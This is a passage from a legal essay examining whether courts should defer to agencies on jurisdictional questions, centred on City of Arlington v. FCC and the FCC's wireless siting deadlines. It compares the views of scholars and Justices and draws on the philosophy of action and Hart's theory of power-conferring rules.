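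For close cases, they proposed that a question is more likely to be jurisdictional if:

- the agency's action would alter the balance of power between the federal government and the states;
- Congress has divided authority between agencies, or between an agency and the courts;
- the agency is claiming a new power after long inaction or after denying that it had the power.

They expected hard cases to become rarer, because Congress would have a reason to define agencies' jurisdiction clearly if it knew courts would not defer to the agencies on it.

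These criteria are easier to apply than a general instruction to look for jurisdiction, but they do not clearly separate power from method. A 90-day deadline affects a city's control over zoning, and so does the FCC's claim that it may set deadlines. Scalia thought the balance between federal and state power was irrelevant in any case, because Congress had already displaced local authority by requiring cities to decide within a reasonable time. The only issue was whether the FCC or the federal courts would define "a reasonable time."

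### Persons, activities and places

Herz gave the clearest definition of jurisdictional questions in *Chevron Is Dead; Long Live Chevron* (2015), although he did not want courts to treat them differently. He defined them as disputes over an agency's authority to regulate "particular persons, activities, or geographical locations". One of his examples is the Federal Trade Commission's decision that lawyers and law firms were "financial institutions" under a 1999 banking law. Another is the Army Corps of Engineers' reading of "waters of the United States" to include wetlands, which meant that people needed a permit to discharge material into them.

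A judge can apply this definition without estimating how important a subject is or how far it lies from an agency's usual work. Herz can also answer Scalia's list of ordinary terms by accepting that disputes over outside salesmen and pole attachments are jurisdictional, because they concern particular persons and activities.

But Herz thought that *Chevron* should apply in full to these questions, because they are disputes about the boundaries of vague terms, which he considered the most typical *Chevron* questions. His definition therefore counts against Scalia's claim that the class does not exist, but supports Scalia's conclusion about deference. Someone who wants de novo review needs a reason beyond the definition. Herz thought the dissenters were also right, because by jurisdiction they meant something else, the power to act with the force of law.

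### The fear that agencies enlarge their own power

The most common reason given for courts to decide jurisdiction themselves is that agencies have an interest in the answer. The International Municipal Lawyers Association argued that agencies tend to view their own jurisdiction favorably, while courts are disinterested, and that few agencies would decide a borderline case against themselves. If courts deferred, the same officials would set the limits of their power, exercise it and enforce it, without much outside review. Gellhorn and Verkuil thought outside pressure made this worse, since Presidents, congressional committees and interest groups often want agencies to do more.

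The evidence for this tendency is mixed. Herz's list of jurisdictional questions includes the EPA's conclusion that greenhouse gases were not "air pollutants" and that it therefore could not regulate them. It also includes a workplace safety agency's decision to apply only to manufacturing a statute meant to protect all workers. Gellhorn and Verkuil acknowledged that the Civil Aeronautics Board led the deregulation of airlines in the 1970s. The FCC refused the wireless industry's request to treat applications as granted once the deadline for deciding them had passed. Agencies may well overreach more often than they hold back, but these examples show that self-interest does not always lead them to seek more jurisdiction.

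A bigger problem for defenders of the line is that an agency's self-interest does not depend on whether a question is jurisdictional. Suppose an agency has undisputed power to charge "reasonable" license fees and keeps the money. It gains from a generous reading of "reasonable", although that question is about how it uses its power. The home loan board had much less to gain from two groups of islands. Herz therefore thought self-aggrandizement was no greater a threat on jurisdictional questions than on others. Fear of self-aggrandizement supports closer review of any reading that enlarges an agency's power, which would include many nonjurisdictional readings and exclude readings that disclaim power.

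### The wording of the Administrative Procedure Act

The other reason for wanting the line is that section 706(2)(C) of the Administrative Procedure Act mentions jurisdiction. It requires courts to set aside agency action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations, or short of statutory right". Herz argued that this wording counts against both sides.

Congress put jurisdiction in the same clause as authority and limitations and gave courts the same instruction for all of them, which counts against special treatment. If Congress had wanted judges to review jurisdiction more strictly, this would have been the natural place to say so. But the clause also counts against Scalia's view that exceeding jurisdiction and exceeding authority are the same thing, because courts usually assume that each word in a statute adds something. Herz suggested that "jurisdiction" could refer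 to the persons, places and things an agency may regulate, and "authority" to the manner and extent of the regulation.

The point against Scalia is the weaker of the two, because the drafters of this Act often used lists. Herz calculated that their definitions of "license" and "licensing" would in theory allow 88 different undertakings. He took this as a sign of care, but it could also mean that they used overlapping words to make sure they left nothing out.

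Other provisions do not settle the matter. Gellhorn and Verkuil relied on section 558(b), under which an agency may issue a substantive order only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". This again mentions jurisdiction separately, but it does not specify whether courts should defer on it. The International Municipal Lawyers Association cited section 706, which instructs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". If that rules out deference on jurisdiction, it rules out deference on every other legal question too, so it gives no reason to treat jurisdiction differently.

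### The tests applied to the wireless statute

The wireless provision that divided the Court is useful for comparing the tests because it raises several kinds of question. One is whether the FCC may make any rule about the time limit, given that Congress preserved local authority and sent most disputes to the courts. Another is whether 90 days is a reasonable period for deciding an application to put an antenna on an existing structure.

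A third question, which was not part of the case, concerns the definition of "personal wireless service facilities", to which the section applies. Congress defined these to include facilities for some telecommunications services that use devices without individual licenses. Suppose a company wants to put up antennas for public Wi-Fi, a city objects, and the FCC decides that the section covers the antennas.

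| Question | Brennan | Gellhorn and Verkuil | International Municipal Lawyers Association | Herz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the FCC make any rule about the time limit? | Jurisdictional | Probably jurisdictional | Jurisdictional | Jurisdictional, if the activity is local zoning |
| Is 90 days reasonable? | Nonjurisdictional | Nonjurisdictional | Nonjurisdictional | Nonjurisdictional |
| Are Wi-Fi antennas covered? | Unclear | Nonjurisdictional | Jurisdictional | Jurisdictional |

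The tests largely agree on the two questions that the Fifth Circuit considered separately. Whether the FCC could make any rule at all is the harder question for Gellhorn and Verkuil, because zoning is far from the agency's usual work but wireless service is central to it.

They disagree about the Wi-Fi antennas. Gellhorn and Verkuil would have a court defer, because they see deciding what counts as a wireless service as part of the FCC's core work. The International Municipal Lawyers Association would have the court decide for itself, because the dispute is about what the agency may regulate. Herz would also call the dispute jurisdictional but would have the court defer. Brennan's test gives no clear answer, because a broad reading of the definition extends both the clause that preserves local authority and the clauses that limit it.

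Much of an agency's interpretive work is answering definitional questions like this one. A judge who accepted that the line exists would still have to choose among the tests before deciding whether to defer.

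## The argument that the real question is who may interpret

Supporters of a third position think a court should first decide, without deference, whether Congress gave the agency authority to settle the meaning of the disputed provision with the force of law. If so, the court should defer to any reasonable reading by the agency, and otherwise it should interpret the provision itself. This approach does not distinguish jurisdictional questions from other questions.

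On this approach, the question about the Wi-Fi antennas is no harder than any other. If Congress authorized the FCC to interpret the definition of wireless facilities, a court defers to the agency on whether the definition covers the antennas, even though the answer determines whom federal law protects. If Congress withheld interpretive authority, a court does not defer even on a detail such as the number of days a city has to decide.

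### The power to bind the public

Merrill and Hickman developed much of this approach in *Chevron's Domain* (2001), while *Mead* was still before the Supreme Court. The Court had said that *Chevron* applied when an agency was "charged with administering" a statute, but had not explained what Congress must do to put an agency in charge. Merrill and Hickman counted fourteen unresolved questions about when the framework applied and named the inquiry that would answer them Step Zero.

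They began by asking why courts had a duty to defer at all. The duty might come from the constitutional separation of powers, from a rule that judges had made for themselves, or from a presumption about what Congress wants. They chose the presumption, partly because it was easier to reconcile with the Administrative Procedure Act. If deference depends on what Congress wants, Congress also controls how far it extends, and courts should look for signs of its wishes in each statute. Merrill and Hickman proposed three principles for doing so:

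1. Congress must have given the agency power to bind the public, through rules or through decisions in individual cases. An agency that only hands out money, investigates or prosecutes does not qualify.
2. The agency must have used that power when it issued the interpretation. People outside the agency then usually get a chance to be heard before the interpretation binds them.
3. These two facts create a presumption of interpretive authority, which a challenger can rebut by showing from the statute as a whole that Congress clearly did not want the agency to be the main interpreter on the disputed issue.

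A judge can apply the first two principles by looking at what kind of power the agency holds and how it acted, without asking how important the subject is. Only the third mattered in the wireless dispute, because the FCC had power to bind the public and had used it. The cities needed the saving clause and the clause about lawsuits to rebut the presumption. They would probably have lost under this version, because it requires clear evidence and both clauses were open to more than one reading.

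### Why the court has to go first

The cities had adopted a similar argument by the time they reached the Supreme Court. According to Grossman (2013), in *City of Arlington v. FCC: Justice Scalia's Triumph*, they argued in their brief that the FCC lacked authority to interpret this one section, and even distinguished that argument from cases about jurisdiction.

Chief Justice Roberts accepted this version of the argument in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. He thought the majority had answered a different argument because "jurisdiction" has too many meanings. Scalia used the word for the whole scope of an agency's statutory authority, so any legal limit on an agency limits its jurisdiction. The International Municipal Lawyers Association used it for the persons, activities and subjects an agency may regulate. Roberts used it for the authority to issue binding interpretations,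 which an agency may have or lack on any question, large or small.

Roberts's main argument was that deferring to an agency on whether it has interpretive authority would be circular. A court defers to an agency because Congress has given the agency that authority, so a court that takes the agency's word for it is relying on the very thing it is supposed to check. Roberts quoted Merrill and Hickman's remark that nobody had ever maintained that Congress would want courts to defer to an agency's view that it is entitled to deference.

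This shows that a court must decide something about delegation on its own, but not how much it must decide. Congress could, without contradiction, give an agency the power to resolve doubts about the reach of its own power. A court would have to find that grant for itself, but could then defer to the agency on those doubts. Scalia in effect treated the FCC's general rulemaking power under section 201(b) as such a grant. So the circularity argument alone does not settle whether a court should defer on the meaning of the saving clause.

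Roberts also thought it was easy to distinguish whether an agency may interpret a provision from whether its interpretation is reasonable. The FCC and the Fifth Circuit had each addressed the two questions in separate passages. This is good evidence that lawyers can separate the questions, but weaker evidence that they always can, because local governments had explicitly challenged the FCC's authority in this case, which gave the agency and the court a reason to address it first.

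### One general grant or many particular ones

Scalia replied that the whole includes all of its parts. If Congress gives an agency general power to make rules under a statute, he reasoned, that power covers every matter the agency is charged with administering, and a court need not look for a separate grant for each provision. He challenged Roberts to name one case in which a general grant was not enough to support deference within the agency's field. Grossman recounts that the government had made a similar point in its brief, that Congress usually delegates in broad terms and can write an exception when it wants one.

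Scalia also objected that Roberts offered no standard for the search. He said judges would weigh all the circumstances, and with thirteen federal appeals courts doing this, nobody could predict which agency rules would bind. Roberts answered that courts would use the normal rules of statutory interpretation, and that a general grant would often be enough. He did not say how the inquiry would turn out in this case, because he would have left it to the Fifth Circuit.

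What happened after *Mead* gives some support to Scalia's worry. Seifter (2014), in *Federalism at Step Zero*, describes lower courts so confused by Step Zero that they found ways to avoid the *Chevron* framework. She welcomes Scalia's simpler test, which asks only whether Congress gave the agency general authority to administer the statute and whether the agency was using that authority. In her view, a test of what Congress intended can be simpler than Congress's intentions.

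The two sides were closer than the tone of their opinions suggests. At oral argument, the government's lawyer conceded that courts decide de novo whether an agency has general power to act with the force of law. Justice Kagan told the cities' lawyer that he was right at one level, but "It's just a level that doesn't help you very much." Scalia, too, accepted that an agency must have authority over the particular matter. He and Roberts disagreed about how specifically a court should check for that authority. Scalia would look for a grant covering the statute, and Roberts would also ask whether the grant reached the particular provision.

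Scalia's test also needs some judgment, because it applies to matters the agency is charged with administering and somebody has to decide what those are. The principle about wholes and parts does not help if the parties disagree over whether a section belongs to the whole, which was the cities' point about the saving clause.

Merrill returned to the subject in *Step Zero After City of Arlington*. According to Seifter, he read Scalia's test as she did but doubted that it would last, and he found Roberts's approach more compelling. Merrill saw the court's task as boundary maintenance, or keeping an agency within the area Congress assigned to it. A court cannot complete that task just by finding a general grant of rulemaking power, because the rest of the statute may put a matter outside the agency's area.

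### Breyer's position

Justice Breyer agreed with Scalia that there is no real distinction between jurisdictional questions and other questions of interpretation, and with Roberts that a judge must decide independently whether Congress delegated interpretive authority. In his U.S. Supreme Court concurrence, he wrote that a judge makes this decision by asking whether Congress clearly settled the disputed point and, if not, whether Congress would have wanted the agency to settle it.

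On the second question, Breyer would consider how complex the program is, how much the issue matters to running it, and whether the subject falls to another agency, besides the agency's expertise and how far the subject is from its usual work. The statute's structure, purposes and history may also help. In the wireless case, he saw the time limit as a minor administrative matter in a complex field. He thought the clauses the cities relied on were consistent with a scheme in which states, localities, the FCC and the courts all had some role.

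Breyer's opinion shows that a judge can answer Roberts's question without deferring to the agency and still reach Scalia's result. But it also shows why Scalia feared a test with many factors. Breyer counted it in the FCC's favor that the provision was minor, although Roberts had insisted that a provision's importance has nothing to do with interpretive authority. A judge who follows Breyer brings back part of the distinction between important and routine questions, now as evidence of what Congress delegated.

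### Whether the majority and the dissent were both right

Herz called *City of Arlington* "a unanimous 6-3 decision" because he thought Scalia and Roberts had correctly answered different questions. He agreed with Scalia that *Chevron* applies to a dispute about which persons or activities an agency may regulate in the same way as it applies to any other dispute. He also agreed with Roberts that courts never defer to an agency on whether *Chevron* applies at all.

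Herz illustrated this with a 2014 federal trial court case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had required only pharmaceutical companies to report certain transfers of exclusive patent rights. The companies argued that the statute allowed only rules that covered every industry. The court found the statute silent on this point, deferred to the FTC and upheld the rule. Herz thought the decision was consistent with both opinions. The judge deferred on the scope of the agency's authority, as Scalia required, but only after deciding independently that the statute was ambiguous and that deference was therefore due.

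The example fits Roberts's dissent less well than Herz suggests. Roberts would have a court defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute only if the court finds that Congress authorized the agency to resolve the ambiguity. Herz himself observed that the trial court had more or less skipped Step Zero. The companies were disputing the reach of the FTC's power to make rules, and a judge following Roberts might well have decided that question without deferring to the agency.

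Herz's reconciliation also makes Roberts's question narrower than it was. In Herz's summary, the dissenters wanted courts to decide whether an agency can act with the force of law "period". Nobody doubted that the FCC could, so if that had been the whole question, Roberts would have had no reason to send the case back. He wanted the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the FCC's power extended to the section at issue, which Scalia thought the general grant had already settled. Distinguishing the senses of "jurisdiction" resolves much of the quarrel, but not this disagreement.

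### Provisions compared with subjects

Authority over a provision is harder to redescribe in the way Scalia did in 1988 than authority over a subject, because a provision has a number and fixed wording, while nobody can say exactly where a subject such as wholesale rates ends. Two judges who disagree about whether zoning delays are part of wireless regulation will still agree on which sentence contains the time limit.

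However, Roberts wrote of authority over the "particular question" and "the statutory ambiguity at issue" as well as over provisions, and lawyers can frame a question as broadly or narrowly as they like. The FCC might have authority to interpret "reasonable period of time" but not to decide how many days a zoning board may take. If a court must find a grant of authority for the narrower question, it has nearly decided the case before it considers deference.

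In the wireless case, even which provision the FCC had interpreted was open to argument. The Fifth Circuit treated the deadlines as an interpretation of two clauses, one requiring a decision within a reasonable period and one letting an applicant sue within 30 days of a failure to act. Roberts mentioned only the first in his closing paragraph. The FCC's general rulemaking power seems to cover defining a reasonable period, but a city could argue that Congress left it to judges to decide when an applicant may go to court.

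The objection that a question can be redescribed is weaker against this argument than against the older distinction, though. In Scalia's examples, both descriptions led to the same legal question, whether the agency had stayed within its statute. But what a provision means and who may settle its meaning are different questions, and a judge can answer one without answering the other. For example, a judge who would have chosen 120 days must accept the FCC's choice of 90 if the agency has interpretive authority and the choice is reasonable, but not if the agency lacks that authority.

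Scalia's own comparison with courts supports this point. Where courts defer, an agency with interpretive authority is somewhat like a court whose mistaken judgment still binds the parties, because it can bind everyone to a reading that the judge considers second best. So Roberts's line marks a real difference, even if judges sometimes have trouble locating it.

### Saving clauses and shared statutes

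The wireless saving clause did not show judges where the FCC's authority ends, because it does not specify who may interpret its exceptions. Congress could have set a clear limit by providing that the FCC may make no rules under the section. Without such words, a judge has a specific text to work from but must still determine who has authority to interpret it.

Statutes that divide power among several agencies are a better example for Roberts. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform passed after the 2008 crisis, authorizes at least eight agencies to make rules. Because several agencies administer the Act, a court has to determine which one has authority over the provision in dispute, and it cannot do that using Scalia's principle about wholes and parts. The answer may be easy where Congress has assigned sections to agencies by name.

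Congress can also divide a statute between an agency and the courts. Roberts relied on *Adams Fruit Co. v. Barrett* (1990), which involved a law that told the Department of Labor to set safety standards for vehicles carrying migrant farmworkers and separately let injured workers sue. The department wanted deference on when workers could sue, and the Court refused because authority over the standards did not include authority over the lawsuits. The two parts of the statute were easy to tell apart, but the Court had already concluded that Congress left no gap for the department to fill, so Scalia could dismiss the discussion of the department's authority as unnecessary to the decision. He read it as establishing only that courts determine the scope of lawsuits that Congress has entrusted to them.

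The limits of an agency's power to interpret are less clear when Congress divides authority by subject. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Attorney General had interpreted "legitimate medical purpose" under the federal drug laws to exclude prescribing drugs for assisted suicide, which Oregon allowed. Everyone agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and that the Attorney General could make some binding rules. The statute limited those rules to matters such as the "registration and control" of drug distribution, and the Court decided for itself that this interpretation fell outside them. Scalia distinguished the case by pointing out that its majority had cited the Communications Act as an example of a broader grant of authority, covering all of a statute's provisions.

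*Gonzales* shows that courts can treat interpretive authority as a separate question. But as Seifter explains, the Justices relied not only on the wording of the grants but also on the states' traditional role in regulating medicine, and they refused to believe that Congress had used an obscure grant to hand that field to the Attorney General. They therefore decided who could interpret the phrase partly by asking whether states usually control the subject. The answer to that question also depends on how the subject is described, because the rule concerned both medical practice and the control of dangerous drugs.

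Seifter discusses a proposal by the law professor Rick Hills that would avoid such judgments by denying *Chevron* deference whenever an agency interprets a statute that also gives authority to state or local governments. Seifter objects that such disputes often depend on facts and policy that agencies understand better than courts do. The rule would be easy to apply to the wireless section, which expressly preserves local authority, but it would deny the FCC deference on its choice of 90 days as well as on its power to set a time limit.

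## Whether every question of method can be restated as a question of power

Before judges can decide whether a statute allowed an agency's action, they have to describe the action, and they can describe it broadly or narrowly. Lawyers call this choice the level of generality. Scalia's argument against distinguishing questions of power from questions of method depends on it, because he thought a narrower description of a power could turn almost any question of method into a question of power. The FCC's tower rule is a good test of whether he was right and, if he was, whether the distinction disappears.

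### The tower rule at five levels

All of these descriptions fit what the FCC did about zoning delays in 2009. They run from the broadest to the narrowest:

1. It regulated communications.
2. It administered the siting provision that Congress added in 1996.
3. It defined "reasonable period of time".
4. It set a presumptive limit of 90 days for antennas on existing structures.
5. It decided when the clock starts and stops.

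The cities in *City of Arlington* asked whether the FCC could make rules under the siting provision. Nobody disputes that the FCC may regulate communications, because Congress created it to do so. A city that lost on the rulemaking question could still object to the definition by arguing that the FCC's role in complaints about radio emissions does not extend to defining how long a zoning board may take.

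Some local governments also objected to fixed periods, arguing that they were incompatible with the duty to consider the nature and scope of each request. The FCC replied that "reasonable" was ambiguous, and that it had already interpreted a similar word in the law on local cable franchises. It added that simpler applications had a shorter period and that a city could try in court to justify taking longer. This exchange was about whether the agency had the power to set a fixed period at all, even though the choice of 90 days looks like a pure question of method.

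A lawyer can also restate the rules for the clock as a question of power. Congress required a decision within a reasonable period "after the request is duly filed", but for most applications already pending, the FCC started the clock on the day it released its ruling. It also excluded the time an applicant spends supplying missing information, but only if the city reports the gap within the first 30 days. An applicant has 30 days to sue after a city fails to act, so if the clock runs out on day 90, the right to sue expires on day 120. A city could therefore ask what authority the FCC has to move the date on which a court may hear a case.

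*CTIA responds to planning groups' protest of shot-clock provision* (Ford, 2010) reports that five associations of local officials and planners asked the FCC to reconsider the 30-day rule. They believed that the agency could not impose any clock, but their petition objected to this rule on practical grounds, such as that a city may be waiting for information from the Federal Aviation Administration. The trade association CTIA answered in terms of power, arguing that if the FCC may interpret the reasonable period, the agency "clearly has authority to interpret how that time is computed". In January 2010 the FCC's wireless bureau refused to suspend the rule because the associations had not shown that it would do them irreparable harm. The bureau did not need to decide whether their objections were sound.

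The FCC's later rules are more detailed. An FCC guide explains that, for small wireless facilities, if a city reports within 10 days that an application is incomplete, the clock restarts at zero once the applicant supplies what is missing. *Reasonable periods of time to act on siting applications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also counts any pre-application period that a city requires, and moves a deadline that falls on a holiday to the next business day. One could even ask whether Congress gave the FCC power to move deadlines off holidays, and that question would have the same form as the one that reached the Supreme Court.

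At every level, a lawyer can ask whether the agency may act, as Scalia thought, but at almost every level the lawyer can also ask how it acts. Setting 90 days was how the FCC defined the period, and defining the period was how it administered the siting provision. Power and method are relative terms, but they still differ, just as north and south differ even though Baltimore is north of Washington and south of Philadelphia.

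CTIA's argument also suggests that most of the restated questions are easy. Power over a whole task usually includes power over its parts, unless a particular text takes a part away. The holiday rule and the siting provision both raise a question of power, but only the siting provision had a saving clause that gave people reason to doubt the answer.

### One act under several descriptions

Philosophers of action have studied the same phenomenon. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man pumping water into a house's tank from a source that someone has poisoned. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the people in the house. Anscombe held that these are four descriptions of one action. Each of the first three describes how he does the next. For example, he operates the pump by moving his arm, and replenishes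 the supply by operating the pump.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a similar example in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson thought these could all describe a single act. Some philosophers instead count a separate act for each description, but Anscombe and Davidson's view is the one that fits Scalia's argument.

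On this view, the FCC performed a single act that can be described both as regulating communications and as defining a phrase. (The fit is imperfect, since the rule about the clock is arguably part of the ruling rather than another description of the whole.) If there was only one act, it cannot be valid as a definition and void as an intrusion on local zoning, so an objection that succeeds at any level of description defeats it. This supports Scalia's claim that using authority in an unauthorized way is the same as exceeding it.

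Two descriptions of the same act may not be interchangeable, because some questions about the act have different answers under each. In Anscombe's example, a man knows he is sawing a plank but doesn't know that it is Smith's. He is intentionally sawing a plank, but he is not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. In Davidson's example, a man has a reason to turn on the light and no reason to alert the prowler, though he does both in a single movement.

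Deference is a matter of whose answer to a question should count, so a court can defer on one question about a ruling and not on another. A judge could decide independently whether the FCC may make rules about siting and then accept the agency's answer on the number of days. The fact that one act has many descriptions therefore supports Scalia on whether the act is valid, but it does not show that courts must review every question about the act in the same way.

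Scalia could reply that in the philosophers' examples, what the man knew and wanted settles which description matters. If nothing similar settles it in a lawsuit, the lawyer who picks the description also picks the standard of review. The best candidate for settling it is the wording Congress used when it granted or withheld the power. A court could insist on that wording and disregard descriptions the parties invent. That works if Congress described the power at the level where the dispute arises. In the siting provision, Congress wrote "reasonable period of time" and "duly filed" but did not specify who should interpret them.

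### No natural place, no clear edge and no line

From examples like the tower rule, people draw three conclusions about the line between jurisdiction and ordinary interpretation, and each needs its own evidence: that where to draw the line is a matter of choice, that the line is vague, and that it does not exist.

The tower rule is good evidence that the line has no natural place. One person might draw it between administering the provision and defining the period, and another between defining the period and choosing 90 days. They could agree on every fact about what the FCC did, and no further fact would show who was right. But many legal lines, such as the age of adulthood or a county border through the middle of a field, have no natural place and are real because someone with authority drew them. The lack of a natural place is a problem for defenders who expect judges to recognize a jurisdictional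 question by its subject. It matters much less to Roberts, who told judges to look for what Congress had granted.

Whether jurisdictional questions have a clear boundary is a separate matter. Herz distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness, which lawyers often confuse. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one sense, as "cool" can mean fashionable or low in temperature. It is vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall" does because no exact height makes a person tall. "Jurisdictional" is both ambiguous and vague, since the Justices in *City of Arlington* used it in different senses and each sense has borderline cases. Some of the apparent uncertainty about the boundary therefore comes from people using the word to draw different boundaries. Agreeing on one sense would reduce the uncertainty, but borderline cases would remain.

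A distinction can exist even if it is vague and some cases are borderline. Suppose someone argues that one inch never makes the difference between being tall and not being tall, so if a seven-foot person is tall, a five-foot person must be too. Each step sounds acceptable, but the conclusion is false.

If vagueness meant that there was no jurisdictional line, there would also be no line between permissible and impermissible readings, which Scalia wanted courts to apply at step two of Chevron. A limit of 90 days was a permissible reading of "reasonable period of time", and a limit of one hour would not have been, but nobody can name the exact number at which a limit becomes too short. Herz favors deferring to agencies on vague terms because studying the text cannot settle a borderline case. That is an argument about who should decide such cases, and it assumes that there is a border.

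Scalia's main argument, though, is that even an apparently clear question of method can be redescribed as a question of power. This argument does not rely on vagueness, because a vague line still has clear cases on either side, and someone seven feet tall does not become short when we describe him differently. Redescription shows that there is no line only if the two kinds of question also have the same legal consequences, so that they differ only in wording. If an agency's action can remain valid when the agency breaks some rules about method, but never when it lacks power, the two kinds of question differ however we describe them.

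### When a rule about method is a condition of power

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules that impose duties from rules that confer powers. The law against theft imposes a duty, which people have whether they want it or not. The law of wills confers a power by letting people who follow certain steps decide what will happen to their property.

Under the Wills Act 1837, a will in England is valid only if two witnesses are present together when the person making it signs it or acknowledges the signature. Someone who uses only one witness commits no offense and breaks no duty, but the will is void. Hart argued that this invalidity is not a kind of punishment. Theft would still be prohibited if a legislature removed the penalty for it, whereas no witness rule would remain if the legislature let wills stand without witnesses.

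The rule that a will must be witnessed concerns how to make a will, but a person who doesn't follow it has not made a valid one. Hart treated such rules and the rules on who is old enough to make a will as parts of the same grant of power. This is a serious problem for the local government groups' test in *City of Arlington*, which did not count "how" as a question of power.

Agencies are subject to similar rules. In his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court, Scalia accepted that an agency claiming deference needs authority to decide the matter "in the particular manner adopted". The Customs Service's tariff letters had been denied deference because of how the agency issued them. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC block state and local requirements that keep companies from providing telecommunications service. In a 2026 statement, an FCC commissioner suggested that the agency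 may have to block unlawful requirements case by case and may lack authority to issue one blanket rule. The choice between a rule and individual decisions is clearly a question of method, but here it is also a question of the agency's power.

But other rules about method only impose duties. A solicitor who drafts a will carelessly may owe the client damages, but the will is still valid. The Supreme Court treated an agency's deadline this way in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986). Congress had told the Secretary of Labor to decide complaints about the misuse of job-training grants within 120 days. The department took longer, but the Court held that missing the deadline did not take away the department's power to order a county to repay the money.

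This is hard to reconcile with Scalia's statement that agencies act ultra vires when they act improperly "no less than when they act beyond their jurisdiction". He could answer that Congress, properly understood, had authorized late decisions, so the department never exceeded its statutory authority. But anyone could give that answer whenever a court upholds an action despite a mistake, so it protects his claim by making it true by definition.

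The time limits for cities show that the same requirement can be written as a duty or as a limit on power. The FCC's 2009 ruling gave cities a duty to decide within 90 days, but a city that missed the deadline could still grant or refuse the application. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026) describes a bill that would keep the 90-day limit but change the effect of missing it. Once an applicant notified a city that the deadline had passed, the law would treat the request as granted, and the city would lose its power to refuse. The FCC has considered a similar change in a review that began in September 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules*.

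So there is a real difference between a requirement that limits a power and one that only imposes a duty. A judge tells them apart by the consequence of a breach, and the requirement's subject is a poor guide. But this difference does not settle who should interpret the requirement. Courts decide for themselves whether a will had enough witnesses, which is a question of power, and whether a solicitor was careless, which is a question of duty.

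### Lines made by stipulation

A legislature can also create a line by stating where it runs. The Supreme Court relied on this possibility when it considered limits on courts in *Arbaugh v. Y & H Corporation* (2006). Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, covers only employers with at least 15 employees. Arbaugh sued the company that ran the Moonlight Cafe for sexual harassment and won a jury verdict. The company then argued for the first time that it had too few employees for the law to apply.

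The Supreme Court explained that parties can never waive or forfeit an objection to a court's power to hear a type of case, and that judges must check for that power even if nobody raises the issue. So if the 15-employee rule limited the court's jurisdiction, Arbaugh would lose her verdict. If it was only something she had to prove, the company had objected too late. All eight participating Justices took the second view, because Congress had put the rule in a separate provision that did not mention the courts' jurisdiction. Congress had, however, set a minimum sum of money in another statute that defines which cases federal courts may hear.

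The Justices adopted a default rule that a requirement is jurisdictional only if Congress clearly says so, rather than asking whether the size of an employer is by nature a matter of power. The Supreme Court repeated the rule in *Reed Elsevier, Inc. v. Muchnick* (2010) and urged courts and litigants to use the word "jurisdictional" only where it applies, because the distinction can be confusing in practice.

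Congress could also label limits on agencies "jurisdictional", but it would have to specify what the label does. The label has settled consequences for courts, such as the rule against waiver, but it had no settled effect on deference to agencies. Even in Scalia's imaginary Common Carrier Act, the word "jurisdiction" did not show who was to interpret the statute. Congress would have to add that courts must decide certain limits de novo, and that instruction would make the word "jurisdictional" unnecessary.

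The House bill takes this approach in the opposite direction, without using the label. It would write the 90- and 150-day limits for most facilities into the statute and start the clock when the applicant takes the first procedural step within its control. Any FCC regulation implementing the section, including its interpretations of the section's terms, would bind courts in suits over local decisions. Congress itself would thus answer most of the questions about the tower rule and assign many of the others to the agency.

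Under the bill, courts would still have to decide whether a regulation implemented the section, because it would bind them only if it did. If the FCC counted days before the applicant's first procedural step, for example, a city could argue that the rule contradicted the section rather than implemented it. The existing uncertainty remains, because the House Rules Committee postponed the bill before a floor vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Local Orgs Happy to See Broadband Permitting Bill Stalled* (2026).

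Accepting that the line is stipulated would mean accepting a good deal of Scalia's argument. If Congress can put the same 15-employee rule on either side of the jurisdictional line, a judge without instructions from Congress cannot tell from the rule itself where it belongs. And if Congress's silence meant that a limit on an agency was nonjurisdictional, most cases would come out as *City of Arlington* did. Scalia regarded *Chevron* as a default of this sort. He wrote that Congress knows to use plain terms to narrow an agency's discretion and "capacious terms" to enlarge it.

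Defenders of the line would be right that such a line is possible and that courts could apply it with real consequences. It could then fairly be called a "mirage" under some statutes but not others. Roberts's position would also gain support, because a court would have to read Congress's stipulation for itself. An agency with the power to interpret the stipulation could read it in a way that left it with no effect.

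But Congress wrote most agencies' statutes without any such rule in mind, so nearly every case under them would depend on the default, which Scalia and Roberts already disagreed about.

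## What happened when courts tried to apply the line

Before the wireless case *City of Arlington*, the federal appeals courts followed different rules on whether to defer to agencies about their jurisdiction. The cities complained in their *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, which urged the Supreme Court to take the case, that this left people to litigate under "a standard of review set by chance".

The appeals courts' decisions show how the distinction worked in practice. Judges may have disagreed about which questions were jurisdictional, or they may have agreed about that and disagreed only about whether to defer. Only the first kind of disagreement would support Scalia's claim that the line is a mirage.

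### The San Juan containers

Deference seems to have decided the main issue in the Third Circuit's *Puerto Rico Maritime Shipping Authority v. Valley Freight Systems Inc* (1988). In 1984 Valley Freight shipped 57 containers between San Juan and Elizabeth, New Jersey, and Miami. The carrier inspected the containers, found undeclared goods, and billed Valley another $71,705.62. Valley admitted that it owed the money if the carrier's published rates applied, but argued that they did not because the carrier had filed them with the wrong agency.

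Congress had given the Federal Maritime Commission exclusive jurisdiction over shipping by water between Puerto Rico and the mainland, and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) exclusive jurisdiction over routes that combined a ship with a truck. The carrier had filed its rates with the ICC because a related company's trucks moved the containers between the ship and a resting place inside each port terminal. But the ICC's power over trucking covered only transportation "on a public highway", and neither terminal was open to the public.

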